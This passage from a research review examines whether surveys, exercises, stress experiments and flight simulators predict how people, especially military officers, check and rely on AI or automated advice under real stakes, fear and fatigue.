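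The mouse experiment seemed to show that people's answers to imaginary dilemmas do not predict what they do in a real one. Before coming to the laboratory, the students had rated ten imaginary dilemmas, mostly about killing one person to save several. Those ratings predicted what students said they would do about imaginary mice (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no link), but did not significantly predict what students did in the laboratory (1.35). The ratings did predict how much students in the laboratory doubted their decision and how uncomfortable it made them.

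Evans and Brandt (2019) tested whether those two odds ratios differed, which nobody had done before, and found no significant difference. With so few students in the hypothetical group, the test had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Bostyn and Roets accept this but still think hypothetical judgements probably relate more closely to hypothetical than to real behaviour. Plunkett and Greene (2019) also question the finding that hypothetical answers did not predict the real choice, but agree that studying hypothetical judgements cannot replace studying real decisions.

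Bostyn's group then ran a larger experiment with human victims and real shocks, reported in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024). Each of the 438 participants faced three people who were working with the researchers. Two of them would get a painful shock unless the participant chose to give it to the third. Participants had answered a set of imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier, as Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. In one, a general had to decide whether to bomb a terrorist hideout, knowing that the bombs would also hit a kindergarten.

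This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest", while *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later version with 794 participants, says in its abstract that hypothetical answers predict behaviour "moderately". Participants' choices did not differ significantly depending on whether they had to harm the third person up close or could do it from a distance.

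The results from the mice and the human volunteers may not conflict. With 192 students, the laboratory part of the mouse experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74, so it could easily have missed a link as weak as 1.35. The experiment with 438 people had a better chance of finding a weak link. Its victims were also human, like those in most of the imaginary dilemmas, which may have made the link stronger. Either way, a survey would be a poor way to choose individual officers, even if an army could learn something from it about officers in general.

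In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) found that people's answers to imaginary trolley problems were linked to their choices with real money four or five years later. He gave 301 people from the earlier study 15 new problems in which bags of money lay on the tracks, each standing for another participant's $1 bonus. One problem, picked at random, would count for real, and the person who decided it would keep their own dollar whatever they chose. People who had always saved the most lives in the earlier study were about 13 percentage points more likely to save the most bonuses every time.

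His results also show that an effect can change direction between imaginary and real problems. People who do well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how readily they overrule an intuitive but wrong answer, were less likely than others to save the most lives consistently in the imaginary problems, but more likely to save the most bonuses in the real ones. A researcher relying on the hypothetical study would have predicted the wrong direction. The switch from lives to dollars may explain the reversal as well as the switch from imaginary to real does, but a move from an exercise to a war also changes several things at once.

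### The second choice

Participants in the experiment with human volunteers watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. This time 35% switched. Many wanted to spread the pain fairly, and one told the researchers they had deliberately done the opposite of their first choice. Others had reasons that a standard dilemma leaves out. Some thought pain was easier to bear in company, so the person sitting alone deserved to be spared. Another preferred to leave the matter to fate rather than be responsible for choosing a victim.

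Bostyn writes that people's first choice did not predict their second, although 65% chose the same option both times. Both can be true if one option is much more popular than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that 77% of people choose the more popular option each time and that their second choice is unrelated to their first. Then 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, will switch by chance, and the other 65% will make the same choice twice.

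Reliance studies also ask people for many decisions, but participants don't usually see any consequences of one decision before they make the next. A targeting officer may learn in the morning that last night's strike killed a family. The officer might then reject good recommendations for a week, or might blame the software and keep approving them. Repeating a vignette 20 times will not show which the officer would do, because no answer has consequences that could affect the next. An exercise could come closer to real conditions if its organisers showed crews the simulated results of each strike before the next recommendation.

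### What incentives do to effort and error

Unlike these moral choices, checking a machine's advice has a correct answer, and an officer who wants to avoid killing the wrong person still has to notice when the advice is wrong. Economists have studied for decades whether people make fewer mistakes when more depends on being right.

Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied participants' pay in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999). Most often, higher pay did not change average performance, although it usually made results less variable. When it did help, it was typically on tasks where trying harder leads to better judgements. They found no replicated study in which higher pay alone made people's violations of rational choice disappear.

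Camerer and Hogarth compare mental work to factory production, which needs both labour and capital. In mental work, the labour is effort and the capital is the knowledge and skill a person brings to the task. Paying people can make them try harder within minutes, but it can't supply skill they don't have.

In the model of checking and detection, effort mostly affects the checking rate *c*, and skill mostly affects the detection rate *d*. If real stakes raise *c* by some amount and leave *d* unchanged, the share of wrong advice that people follow falls by that amount times *d*. The same extra effort therefore prevents many more mistakes when errors are easy to see. All the numbers in this table are invented.

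| Kind of error | *c*, low stakes | *c*, real stakes | *d* | Wrong advice followed, low stakes | Wrong advice followed, real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious to anyone who looks | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 52% | 28% |
| Subtle | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 88% | 82% |

If stakes were the only difference between an exercise and war, an exercise with obvious errors would greatly overstate how much wrong advice people follow in war. An exercise with subtle errors would be nearly right, because most people miss those errors however hard they try. An enemy who wants to fool a targeting system will prefer subtle errors, so the exercise with subtle errors is probably the better guide to deliberate deception.

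Most of the experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed used small payments. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested much larger ones in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. For a correct answer, they paid nothing, a normal laboratory amount, or a hundred times that amount, which was more than a month's income. Students took about 40% longer when the largest payment was at stake, but their answers improved very little or not at all. The biggest improvement came on problems with a tempting intuitive answer, where students relied less on their first thought.

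One of the biases was base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is when judging evidence about it. This could easily affect targeting. In an invented example, software flags 90% of missile launchers and 10% of civilian lorries, and one vehicle in 20 is a launcher. Out of 1,000 vehicles, it flags 45 of the 50 launchers and 95 of the 950 lorries, so only 32% of the flagged vehicles are launchers. An officer who neglects the base rate will think about 90% of them are. If soldiers are like the students in Nairobi, fear of killing a lorry driver will make the officer look at the screen for longer but won't correct this mistake. Showing the officer the 32% figure would probably help more.

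Johnson's participants had an AI to advise them, and they also took longer without becoming more accurate when he raised the stakes. The large payments in Nairobi make it harder to argue that his bonus was too small. But the Nairobi problems tested reasoning, and some mistakes in relying on automation are simpler. Several students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment never opened a gauge that would have shown them the error. More effort would help people like them, though perhaps not the 11 who opened every gauge and still missed the contradiction.

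### Swiss voters and American radiologists

The experiments described so far used students and other volunteers in unfamiliar situations. Two comparisons studied the kinds of decisions that participants, or people like them, made in ordinary life.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares survey answers with real votes in Switzerland. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let voters decide by secret ballot whether each foreign resident who applied could become a citizen. Voters received a leaflet describing the applicants. The researchers later surveyed people from the same population, described imaginary applicants in similar terms, and measured how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, changed an applicant's chances.

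The surveys matched the referendums well. The most accurate design showed two applicants side by side, and its estimated effects were within about two percentage points of the real ones on average. This is good evidence that a survey can identify the reasons behind real decisions, and stronger support for vignettes than anything in the research on trolley problems.

But the real decision was nearly as easy as the imaginary one. A voter read a leaflet, marked a ballot in private and seldom heard any more about it. One vote rarely changed the result, so nobody had to feel personally responsible for a rejection. Voters also had no reason to hurry and little to gain. The comparison shows that people mark a survey much as they mark a ballot, but not that an officer who alone approves a strike will decide as he did in a questionnaire.

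Radiologists carry more responsibility for their decisions, and they showed a clearer gap between laboratory and clinic. In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists read breast X-rays in a laboratory study, where their answers affected no patient. Each had already read some of the same images in the clinic. As a group, they performed significantly better in the clinic (*p* = 0.035) and differed less from one another there.

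In both places, the radiologists examined each image before judging it, so *c* was 1 throughout. The difference must lie in how well they looked or how they judged what they saw, which would make it a difference in *d*. This qualifies the lesson from Nairobi, because stakes may improve detection when people already have the skill but don't use all of it in a study. A trained analyst who glances at a simulated target may also have unused skill.

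But consequences may not explain the whole gap. The laboratory sets contained a much higher share of cancers than radiologists see in a clinic, and a radiologist who expects many cancers may judge a doubtful shadow differently. Reliance experiments have a similar problem, because researchers plant far more errors than a good system makes. Whatever the cause, the smaller spread in the clinic suggests that a laboratory study can exaggerate the differences between experts. An army that tested nine analysts in an exercise and dismissed the worst three might lose people who would do well enough at their real jobs.

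### When the gap is likely to be small

Giving people realistic context is the best-supported way to close the gap between imaginary and real choices. The full laboratory procedure brought imaginary choices into line with real ones, and the Swiss survey worked when it gave people much the same information as the voters had. This favours studying reliance on AI with the real software, the real displays and a whole shift's work, rather than with a recommendation described in a paragraph.

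The gap between hypothetical and real choices is probably wider when a study leaves out self-interest. The largest difference came from the experiment in which people could profit from someone else's pain, while the Swiss voters, who had little to gain, behaved almost as they did in the survey. A survey about strikes usually leaves out the officer's interest in a quiet night, a good report from a superior and the survival of nearby friends. Exercise organisers could include some of these interests by counting missed targets against a crew as well as wrong strikes.

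The evidence on expertise is weaker, since none of these studies compared how large the gap is in experts and in novices. Experts bring their real knowledge to a study, so the study should show which errors they can detect. The results from radiologists suggest that it may not show how often experts will detect those errors in practice, because they may take a study less seriously than their work. A study of serving officers is therefore better than a study of students, but recruiting officers doesn't by itself remove hypothetical bias.

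### How far this is from killing

The worst harm in any of these experiments was a painful shock or a missed meal, and the largest reward was somewhat more than a month's income. Participants also had good reason to think that nothing terrible could happen, because a university had allowed the experiment. One participant in FeldmanHall and colleagues' study knew that Milgram's shocks were fake, but took research ethics as proof that these were real, because researchers "couldn't do that anymore". People who trust a university to protect the victim may do things they would not do in a war, where nobody offers that protection.

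Researchers also can't infer much about the effect of enormous stakes from the effect of small ones. Suppose that going from no consequences to a mild shock makes people 10 points more willing to act. Killing might make them 50 points more willing, or it might make them refuse altogether, because it is permanent and a soldier may have to live with it for decades. The Nairobi experiment is the best evidence on what happens as stakes grow, and it suggests that even a hundredfold increase in money barely improves accuracy. But it involved no harm to anyone else, and none of these experiments put participants in physical danger.

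Some researchers hope that studies can use losses of money in place of deaths. Colman and colleagues cite their own earlier evidence that people judge economic harms in trolley problems by the same pattern as deaths and serious injuries. But those judgements were hypothetical, so they don't show whether people treat real killing the way they treat real losses of money.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain because real stakes change both the possible gain and the possible harm. In the experiment with shocks and money, the reward seems to have gained more weight than the harm when both became real. In war, an officer's possible gain may be survival and the possible harm may be the death of a family, so both are far larger. The effect depends on which grows more, and that will differ between a crew under attack and a staff far from the front.

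Researchers could still get closer to real stakes than they have. Bostyn's group gave real shocks to consenting volunteers, and a reliance experiment could do the same. Trained operators would check an AI's recommendations, some of them wrong. Each wrong strike they approved would give one volunteer a brief shock, and each real target they missed would give another volunteer a shock, so operators could not spare both by rejecting every recommendation. Half of the operators, chosen at random, would do the same task without the shocks. If the software logged every piece of evidence the operators opened, comparing the two groups would show whether real harm to another person changes *c*, *d* or neither, at least when the harm is small.

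## What fear, danger and lost sleep do to the checking of advice

The experiments with money, meals and mild shocks never put participants in danger or kept them awake for days. Stress induction, which means deliberately causing fear, strain or exhaustion in participants, can supply some of these missing conditions. Researchers have used it on soldiers since at least the 1950s, mostly to study shooting, memory and reaction times. Hardly any have given frightened or exhausted people advice from a machine, so predictions about reliance depend largely on how stress affects the abilities people need to check advice.

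| Method | What participants experience | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Staged accident | Belief that they may die, or have badly hurt someone | Consent |
| Threat of electric shock | Waiting for brief pain | Any risk of lasting harm |
| Trier Social Stress Test | Judgement by unfriendly strangers | Physical danger |
| Opponents who fire back | Brief pain and a human enemy | Risk of death |
| Mock captivity | Pain, hunger, isolation and humiliation | Captors who might really kill |
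| Navy SEAL selection | Days of cold, exertion and almost no sleep | A way to separate these causes |
| One night awake | Sleepiness | Fear, and exhaustion that builds up over days |

### Why hard exercises seldom frighten soldiers

In the 1950s, the US Army paid George Washington University's Human Resources Research Office to find out why some soldiers fail to use their skills in battle. The researchers first tried to reproduce the physical conditions of combat (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress*, 1959). Soldiers marched 12 miles on little sleep, ran through a mock village and defended a foxhole while small explosive charges went off about 10 yards away. Tests afterwards showed no sign of stress.

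The researchers then made soldiers cross rope bridges about 60 feet above the ground while live rounds passed overhead. Most soldiers said it was exciting and enjoyable. In a third attempt, one group spent three days and nights tired, harassed and badly fed while another played cards and relaxed. The two groups performed equally well afterwards, and the card players tended to be more upset.

The researchers concluded that soldiers generally don't believe the Army would expose them to real harm outside combat. Their early tests may also have been too crude to detect stress, since they included tasks such as crossing out letters after the danger had passed. But if soldiers do feel this safe, a live-fire exercise shows how a staff uses an AI system when tired and surrounded by noise, but provides little evidence of how it would use the system when afraid.

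### Soldiers who believed the danger was real

To solve this, the researchers staged accidents. In one, each soldier sat alone at a radio post in a Californian canyon, with orders to report any aircraft he saw. After about 25 minutes, he overheard messages about stray artillery shells, and hidden charges began to explode nearby. His transmitter seemed to have failed and headquarters seemed to have lost his position, so he had to repair the radio to be rescued. Ten of the 29 soldiers ran away. None of the 40 soldiers in the comparison groups did, but they had to repair the radio for more ordinary reasons, such as getting food.

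On average, the soldiers who stayed took about as long to repair the radio as the comparison groups, but their times varied more. The average excludes the ten who ran, who were probably the most frightened. A study of AI advice under fear could be skewed in the same way if it counted only the decisions of people who kept working.

Another deception came closer to the fear of having killed the wrong person. A soldier connected some wires as instructed and threw a switch, which set off an explosion in the canyon below. A voice on the intercom told him that a man was badly hurt and asked whether he was sure he had done the wiring right. He had to call an ambulance, but the telephone didn't work until he repaired it.

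The 28 soldiers who believed this were slower to begin the repair and to follow the wiring diagram than soldiers who thought they were taking a test. Many said they had read the instructions repeatedly without taking them in. One left a panel in place because it was screwed down, although a screwdriver was on the shelf beside him. Another persuaded himself that the messages were for somebody else and did nothing. These soldiers had good reason to be careful but performed worst. They still reacted to a warning light as fast as the comparison groups, so the stress seems to have impaired their understanding more than their alertness.

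*Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress* (Berkun, 1964) also describes soldiers who believed their aircraft was about to crash-land. When the crew asked them to fill in emergency forms, they did so less well than on the ground, according to Gizmodo's *How Well Would You Fill Out Forms During a Plane Crash*. Some soldiers wrote warnings to later passengers on the air-sickness bags, so even a convincing deception may not work for long.

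Berkun, Bialek and colleagues (1962) say openly in *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man*, their main account of the work, that they wanted to arouse fear of death or injury. None of the soldiers had volunteered. The researchers argued that the deceptions depended on surprise and that volunteers would not have been typical soldiers. As precautions, they chose healthy men and watched them from hiding, and a psychologist explained the deception to each man straight afterwards. They found no lasting harm in interviews a week or two later, but trainees may not have felt free to complain to researchers working for the Army.

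Nobody could repeat these experiments in the United States today. With narrow exceptions, American law forbids the military to pay for experiments on people who have not given informed consent. The American Psychological Association's ethics code also forbids psychologists to deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Asking for consent would spoil the experiment, because soldiers who had agreed to a staged disaster would suspect that any disaster was staged.

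### Pain, embarrassment and opponents who fire back

Modern researchers use milder methods that people can agree to in advance. In a threat-of-shock experiment, participants wear an electrode and learn that a shock may come while one signal is on the screen but not while another is. Each person does the same task under threat and in safety, so the effect of the threat is easy to isolate. In 2013, Oliver Robinson and colleagues used this method to test how well people could hold back a habitual key press. Participants made fewer mistakes under threat. Mild fear can therefore make people better at stopping themselves, which might help an operator who has got used to pressing "accept".

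The Trier Social Stress Test, which Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues published in 1993, causes stress through embarrassment. Participants prepare a short speech, deliver it to a panel that shows no encouragement, and then do mental arithmetic aloud. In 2004, Sally Dickerson and Margaret Kemeny reviewed 208 laboratory stress studies and found that tasks raised the stress hormone cortisol most when participants could not control the outcome and other people were judging them. A staff officer briefing an impatient general is in a similar position, so the test may model stress at a headquarters better than stress in combat.

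Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans, who study human movement in the Netherlands, made police exercises more threatening. In a 2012 experiment with Geert Savelsbergh, they had 36 police officers decide whether to shoot suspects who suddenly appeared on a screen and either drew a gun or surrendered. During half of the test, a machine could fire small plastic bullets at the officers.

Under this threat, officers shot more of the surrendering suspects, and their aim was worse. Their eye movements hardly changed, so they seem to have looked at the same evidence but acted more on what they feared they would see. In the checking model, the threat lowered *d* but did not change *c*. An AI warning that an aircraft is hostile might have a similar, though untested, effect on an air-defence crew, because it would lead frightened people to expect an attack just before they look at the evidence.

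Practice under threat seems to help. In an earlier experiment, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans had some officers train against opponents who fired soap cartridges at them, while others trained on cardboard targets. Afterwards, the first group shot about as well under threat as without it, while the second still shot worse. This supports the modest version of the carry-over view, but only for training that includes some of the pressure.

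### What captives remember

The harshest stress researchers can still study comes from military training that would happen anyway. At the US Navy's survival school, trainees spend days evading capture in the wild and are then held in a mock prison camp. About 12 hours after arriving, each faces an interrogator alone for half an hour. The interrogator may slap them, punch them in the abdomen or slam them into a wall. Trainees are then kept in isolation with little food or sleep.

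Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, tested whether trainees could recognise their interrogator afterwards. In a live line-up, trainees identified the right person 30% of the time after a high-stress interrogation and 62% of the time after a low-stress one. Trainees who were certain of their choice were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2025).

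A later experiment comes closer to testing reliance on bad advice. In *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013) studied 861 trainees. An hour after the interrogation, a researcher entered the cells of 85 of them with a photograph of a man the trainees had never met, and asked questions such as "Did your interrogator give you a blanket?" After their release, trainees looked at nine photographs, none of which showed their real interrogator.

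| | No misleading photograph | Misleading photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Picked somebody from the nine photographs | 84 of 158 (53%) | 77 of 85 (91%) |
| Picked the man in the misleading photograph | 13 of 158 (8%) | 65 of 85 (76%) |

Some trainees instead watched a video that falsely showed guards carrying weapons during a propaganda lecture the group had attended. Of those who recognised the instructors in the video, 51% later said they had seen weapons, compared with 11% of those who saw unfamiliar instructors. Familiarity may similarly make a staff that has worked with an AI system for months more likely to accept its mistakes.

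This experiment had no calm comparison group, so it can't show that stress made trainees more open to suggestion. People also accept false suggestions about events that were not stressful. *Correcting myths about stress and memory* concludes that researchers can't yet say in general whether stress during an event harms or helps memory of it, because the effect depends on many other conditions.

The results also apply only to checks that rely on memory. An officer who compares a recommendation with something from last night's briefing may be confident but wrong, while one who can reopen the drone footage doesn't need to remember it.

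### Days without sleep

*Caffeine effects on marksmanship during high-stress military training* (2003) describes Hell Week, a part of Navy SEAL selection that combines sleep loss, combat scenarios and cold, wet conditions. Scientists from the US Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine studied trainees who had slept for only one hour in 73 hours on duty. *Soldiers "Drunk" with Fatigue* (2003) reports that the average number of errors in one test of quick decisions rose from one or two to more than 15.

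The trainees were cold, exhausted and under pressure as well as sleepy, so comparing their performance before and after can't show which of these caused the decline. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 68 trainees to take either a placebo or one of three doses of caffeine after 72 hours. The two larger doses improved vigilance, learning and reaction times, which suggests that sleepiness caused part of the decline. Caffeine did not improve their marksmanship.

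In *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers*, Erez, Lieberman and colleagues instead let 28 Israeli soldiers take as much caffeine as they liked during a 96-hour combat exercise. That is closer to how soldiers live in war, but people who feel worse may take more caffeine, which makes its effect hard to measure.

One night without sleep can affect the skill that the aircraft experiment at West Point tested. Researchers had 49 West Point cadets quickly sort things by combining several features, then repeat the task 24 hours later. Twenty-one of the cadets had not slept in between. The University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (2009) reports that lost sleep impaired this ability, which soldiers use to tell enemies from civilians.

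Lost sleep also makes it harder for people to adapt to unexpected changes, as Ferguson reports in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, an article about an experiment at Washington State University. If an enemy learned to fool a targeting system that had been right for weeks, a tired staff might see the first errors and still keep treating the system as reliable.

### How these studies compare with real danger

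Survival school seems to produce some of the strongest physical reactions of any method still in use. Morgan and colleagues report that cortisol and norepinephrine, another stress hormone, rise higher during the interrogation than during a first night landing on an aircraft carrier or a first skydive. The Trier test is milder, though it typically raises cortisol in saliva to between two and four times its starting level.

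Berkun's team could not attach sensors to soldiers without giving the deception away, so they counted eosinophils, white blood cells that become scarcer in the blood under stress. The count fell in 15 of 16 soldiers who believed they had caused an injury, and did not change significantly in the comparison groups. This confirms that the deception upset the soldiers, but the count cannot be converted into a cortisol level and compared with those measured at survival school.

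Real combat doesn't always produce extreme levels of stress hormones. In the 1960s, the psychiatrist Peter Bourne and colleagues measured breakdown products of the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of American soldiers in Vietnam. Seven helicopter ambulance medics had about the same levels on days when they flew into combat as on days when they didn't. In a small Special Forces team expecting an attack, the officers' levels rose on the day they thought it would come, while most of the enlisted men's fell. The officers had to make decisions and answer to headquarters, while the enlisted men kept busy with familiar preparations.

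These samples were tiny, but they suggest that an ordinary day at war may be less stressful for an experienced crew, at least by this measure, than half an hour of interrogation is for a trainee. Survival school may therefore be a better guide to the worst moments of a war than to most of it. Heart rates are harder to compare, because running and carrying a load also raise them, and many of the records from real danger come from pilots. Similar readings would not prove that people were thinking in similar ways, because a frightened officer and an excited one may have the same pulse.

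### Tired people checking a machine

Experiments on fatigue come closest to measuring reliance itself. In the best of them, Manzey's group in Berlin had 32 engineering students operate a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, once by day and once between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half of the students did the night session first. An automated aid diagnosed each fault correctly until the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis.

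| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students, tested at night, checked more and made fewer mistakes. By day, the nine who rejected the wrong diagnosis opened every reading they needed, while the seven who followed it opened only 61.5% on average. If all seven skipped something, the share of students who checked fully (*c*) was 9/16, or 0.56, and the share of those who then caught the error (*d*) was 1. By night, at least 15 of the 16 must have checked well enough to catch the error. Even if everyone checked fully at night, the tired students would have done as badly as the rested ones only if *d* had fallen to about 0.56.

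The researchers suggest that sleepy people know they are likely to make mistakes and try harder to avoid them, and that checking may also help them stay awake. But they warn that this may happen only when people have little else to do. The sample was also small. The difference between seven and one is significant on an exact test (*p* = 0.04), but it would not have been if one more student had followed the bad advice at night (*p* = 0.11).

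Clegg, Wickens and colleagues ran a similar experiment with less sleep loss in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. Their 49 participants used the same simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without having to stay up overnight. Before the aid's first wrong diagnosis, the early group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the afternoon group, a medium-sized difference (Cohen's *d* = 0.67). Only the early group took more steps to verify the wrong diagnosis than it had taken to verify a correct one.

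This extra effort achieved very little. On average, only 17% of the repairs that participants ordered for that fault were correct, and the time of day made no significant difference. On a later fault, with no aid, they got 66% right. Tiredness may make people look harder, but they still need to know how to recognise an error, so training may explain why checking helped in Berlin but not here. The Berlin students had practised for four hours and passed a test, whereas Clegg and colleagues set aside about an hour to teach the task.

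Only one recent experiment of this kind used military operators doing something like their own job. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 trained American personnel awake for about 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects while software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly. They had to accept or reject each circle.

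| | Rested | After midnight | After about 24 hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong cue | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Rejected a correct cue | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Average trust in the software, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not change how people used the software. The data favour that conclusion for correct cues, but for wrong cues they are about equally consistent with fatigue having no effect and with it making operators slightly more careful. The tired sessions also always came last, when operators had had more practice. Operators finished the final session in 73 minutes on average, compared with 103 when rested, and found no fewer targets.

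Operators' trust in the software fell during the night, but they kept accepting its cues at much the same rate. They also became more confident when they wrongly reported a harmless object as a target, with their average rating rising from 2.11 to 2.46 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in correct reports stayed the same. The Navy uses such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so fatigue could make errors harder for the next person to catch, even if the operator makes no more of them.

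### Frightened people and advice

The US Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme in 1990 in response to the USS Vincennes disaster. Its researchers studied teams in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew tracks and fights threats. They created stress with ambiguous radar contacts, heavy workloads and time pressure, but the participants were not in danger.

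The TADMUS programme produced a prototype display that listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what an aircraft was doing. It was meant to help officers who had settled on one explanation too early. Tests of the display mainly measured how well teams understood the situation and defended the ship. They did not measure how often teams followed a wrong recommendation, so TADMUS is better evidence about how to present information under pressure than about automation bias.

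Some of the psychologists involved also doubted that thorough checking is always best. In a 1997 experiment, Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas taught some Navy trainees to review all the evidence systematically and others to scan it quickly and selectively. The quick scanners did better, both in calm conditions and under stress. When time is short, an operator who knows which reading would expose an error may do better to open only that one. Researchers who score every skipped reading as carelessness would misjudge that operator.

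Fear might affect reliance directly. In an earlier experiment, Driskell and Salas found that people under stress paid more attention to a partner's opinion, whether the partner's status was higher or lower than their own. If people respond to software as they do to a human partner, stress will make them more willing to take its advice, good or bad. But they may not treat software that way. The French aircrew, for example, preferred a human adviser.

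Few experiments since 2020 have deliberately put military personnel under strain while they used an automated aid. Smith and colleagues ran one of them, using sleep loss as the strain. No published experiment appears to have frightened soldiers, given them AI advice and recorded both how often they checked it and how often they caught its errors.

### Checking, detection or attention

The indirect evidence suggests that fear mainly lowers detection. The police officers under fire kept looking at the right places but shot more people who were surrendering, and the soldiers who thought they had hurt someone read their instructions without understanding them. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated heart emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out the checklist steps they had rehearsed, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. If drill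 also protects only *c* in a frightened crew, a log of the gauges it opened would make the crew look more careful than it was.

Moderate tiredness seems to work differently. It raised checking in both experiments with the life-support simulation and did not clearly reduce the number of errors people caught in either. This is some evidence that people grow more careful when they feel at risk of making a mistake. The effect probably has a limit. The Berlin students had lost one night's sleep and had a single main task, while the SEAL trainees had slept for one hour in three days and made many times their usual number of errors. A staff in its second week of war may be closer to the trainees' condition.

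This care also leads tired people to neglect other things. At night, the Berlin students took longer to respond to a side task. In another test by Clegg and colleagues, participants had to keep a moving target under control while watching for a red light, among other jobs. They noticed the light 85% of the time in the late afternoon and 64% at 5 a.m., and the gap appeared only when the target was hard to control. A tired operator may therefore check the recommendation on the screen properly but miss a warning elsewhere that the system failed to flag. Fatigue could make errors of commission rarer and errors of omission more common, and most reliance experiments count only errors of commission.

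Researchers could learn much more without deceiving anyone, because survival schools and police forces already put people through frightening training. Volunteers could spend ten minutes checking an AI's recommendations, some of them wrong. Half would do this shortly before a mock interrogation or firefight, and the other half straight afterwards. Repeating the task with rested and sleepless trainees would show whether the extra care that comes with mild fatigue persists when people are afraid.

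## Whether behaviour in flight simulators matches behaviour in flight

Researchers have compared simulation with real danger for longer in aviation than in any other field. Pilots have trained in simulators since the 1930s and then flown real aircraft, where instruments and radar record much of what they do. Researchers have used such records to study whether skills learned in the simulator carry over to flight, whether a pilot's body reacts the same way in both, and whether pilots follow automated advice as readily. A simulator can match flight in one of these respects but not in others. For example, it may teach a pilot to land without frightening him, and a pilot who knows how to follow an automated command may still decline to follow it in flight.

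### Flight hours saved

The usual measure of how well a simulator teaches is the transfer effectiveness ratio, the number of flight hours it saves for each hour spent in it:

(hours the control group needs − hours the simulator group needs) / simulator hours

Suppose student pilots need 10 hours in an aircraft before they can safely fly alone, but only 7 if they first spend 4 hours in a simulator. The ratio of flight hours saved to simulator hours is (10 − 7)/4, or 0.75, so each simulator hour replaces an average of 45 minutes of flying. The ratio usually falls as students spend longer in the simulator. If another 4 hours there saved only one more flight hour, the ratio for those extra hours would be 0.25. The extra hours might still be worthwhile, because simulators cost much less to run than aircraft.

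Reviews of simulator training have mostly been favourable. Hays and colleagues (1992) searched 247 reports for the US Navy and found 26 experiments with enough detail to combine, 19 of them on jets. Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training* reports that more than 90% of the review's jet comparisons favoured adding simulator training to aircraft training. Carretta and Dunlap (1998) reviewed later studies for the US Air Force and found that simulators helped pilots learn to land, bomb accurately and fly on instruments, although the benefit levelled off after about 25 simulated missions. They also criticised the small samples and missing control groups in this research.

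Saved training hours are weak evidence about reliance under danger, because both groups take their final test in the aircraft, so the ratio doesn't compare what pilots do in the simulator with what the same pilots do in the air. Carretta and Dunlap also found that simple simulators often trained pilots as well as realistic ones. A command-post exercise could likewise train a staff to check an AI's recommendations and still give a poor estimate of how often the staff will check them in a war.

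### Heart rates and surprises

Glenn Wilson and colleagues (1989) compared pilots' heart rates in real and simulated emergencies and found that they rose more in the real ones. Such comparisons are based on a handful of cases because researchers can't arrange real emergencies.

Planned missions allow a fairer comparison. Staffan Magnusson (2002) measured the reactions of military pilots who flew similar air-to-ground missions in a simulator and in an aircraft. Their hearts beat faster in the air, but their reactions followed much the same pattern over the mission in both. A comparison by Hans Veltman, published the same year, found broadly similar results. On this evidence, simulators have relative validity for showing which parts of a mission are hardest on the pilot. The higher heart rate in the air is more difficult to interpret, because tight turns in a real aircraft strain the heart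 even when the pilot is calm.

Simulated emergencies also differ from real ones in that pilots expect them. Airline pilots practise the same few failures at every training session, usually at the same point in the flight. Casner and colleagues (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on familiar emergencies, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off, both as presented in training and when the pilots had no reason to expect them. The pilots responded well and consistently to the emergencies they expected, but less appropriately and with much more variation between pilots when the same emergencies surprised them.

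All of this happened in a simulator, so the pilots were never in danger. Surprise alone was enough to make trained people perform worse. This helps researchers design reliance studies, because they can surprise people without frightening them. Staff who know that the organisers of an exercise have planted errors will probably look for them, so the exercise will overstate how often staff normally check recommendations. The estimate would be better if the first bad recommendation came on the third day, after hundreds of good ones.

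### How TCAS issues a command

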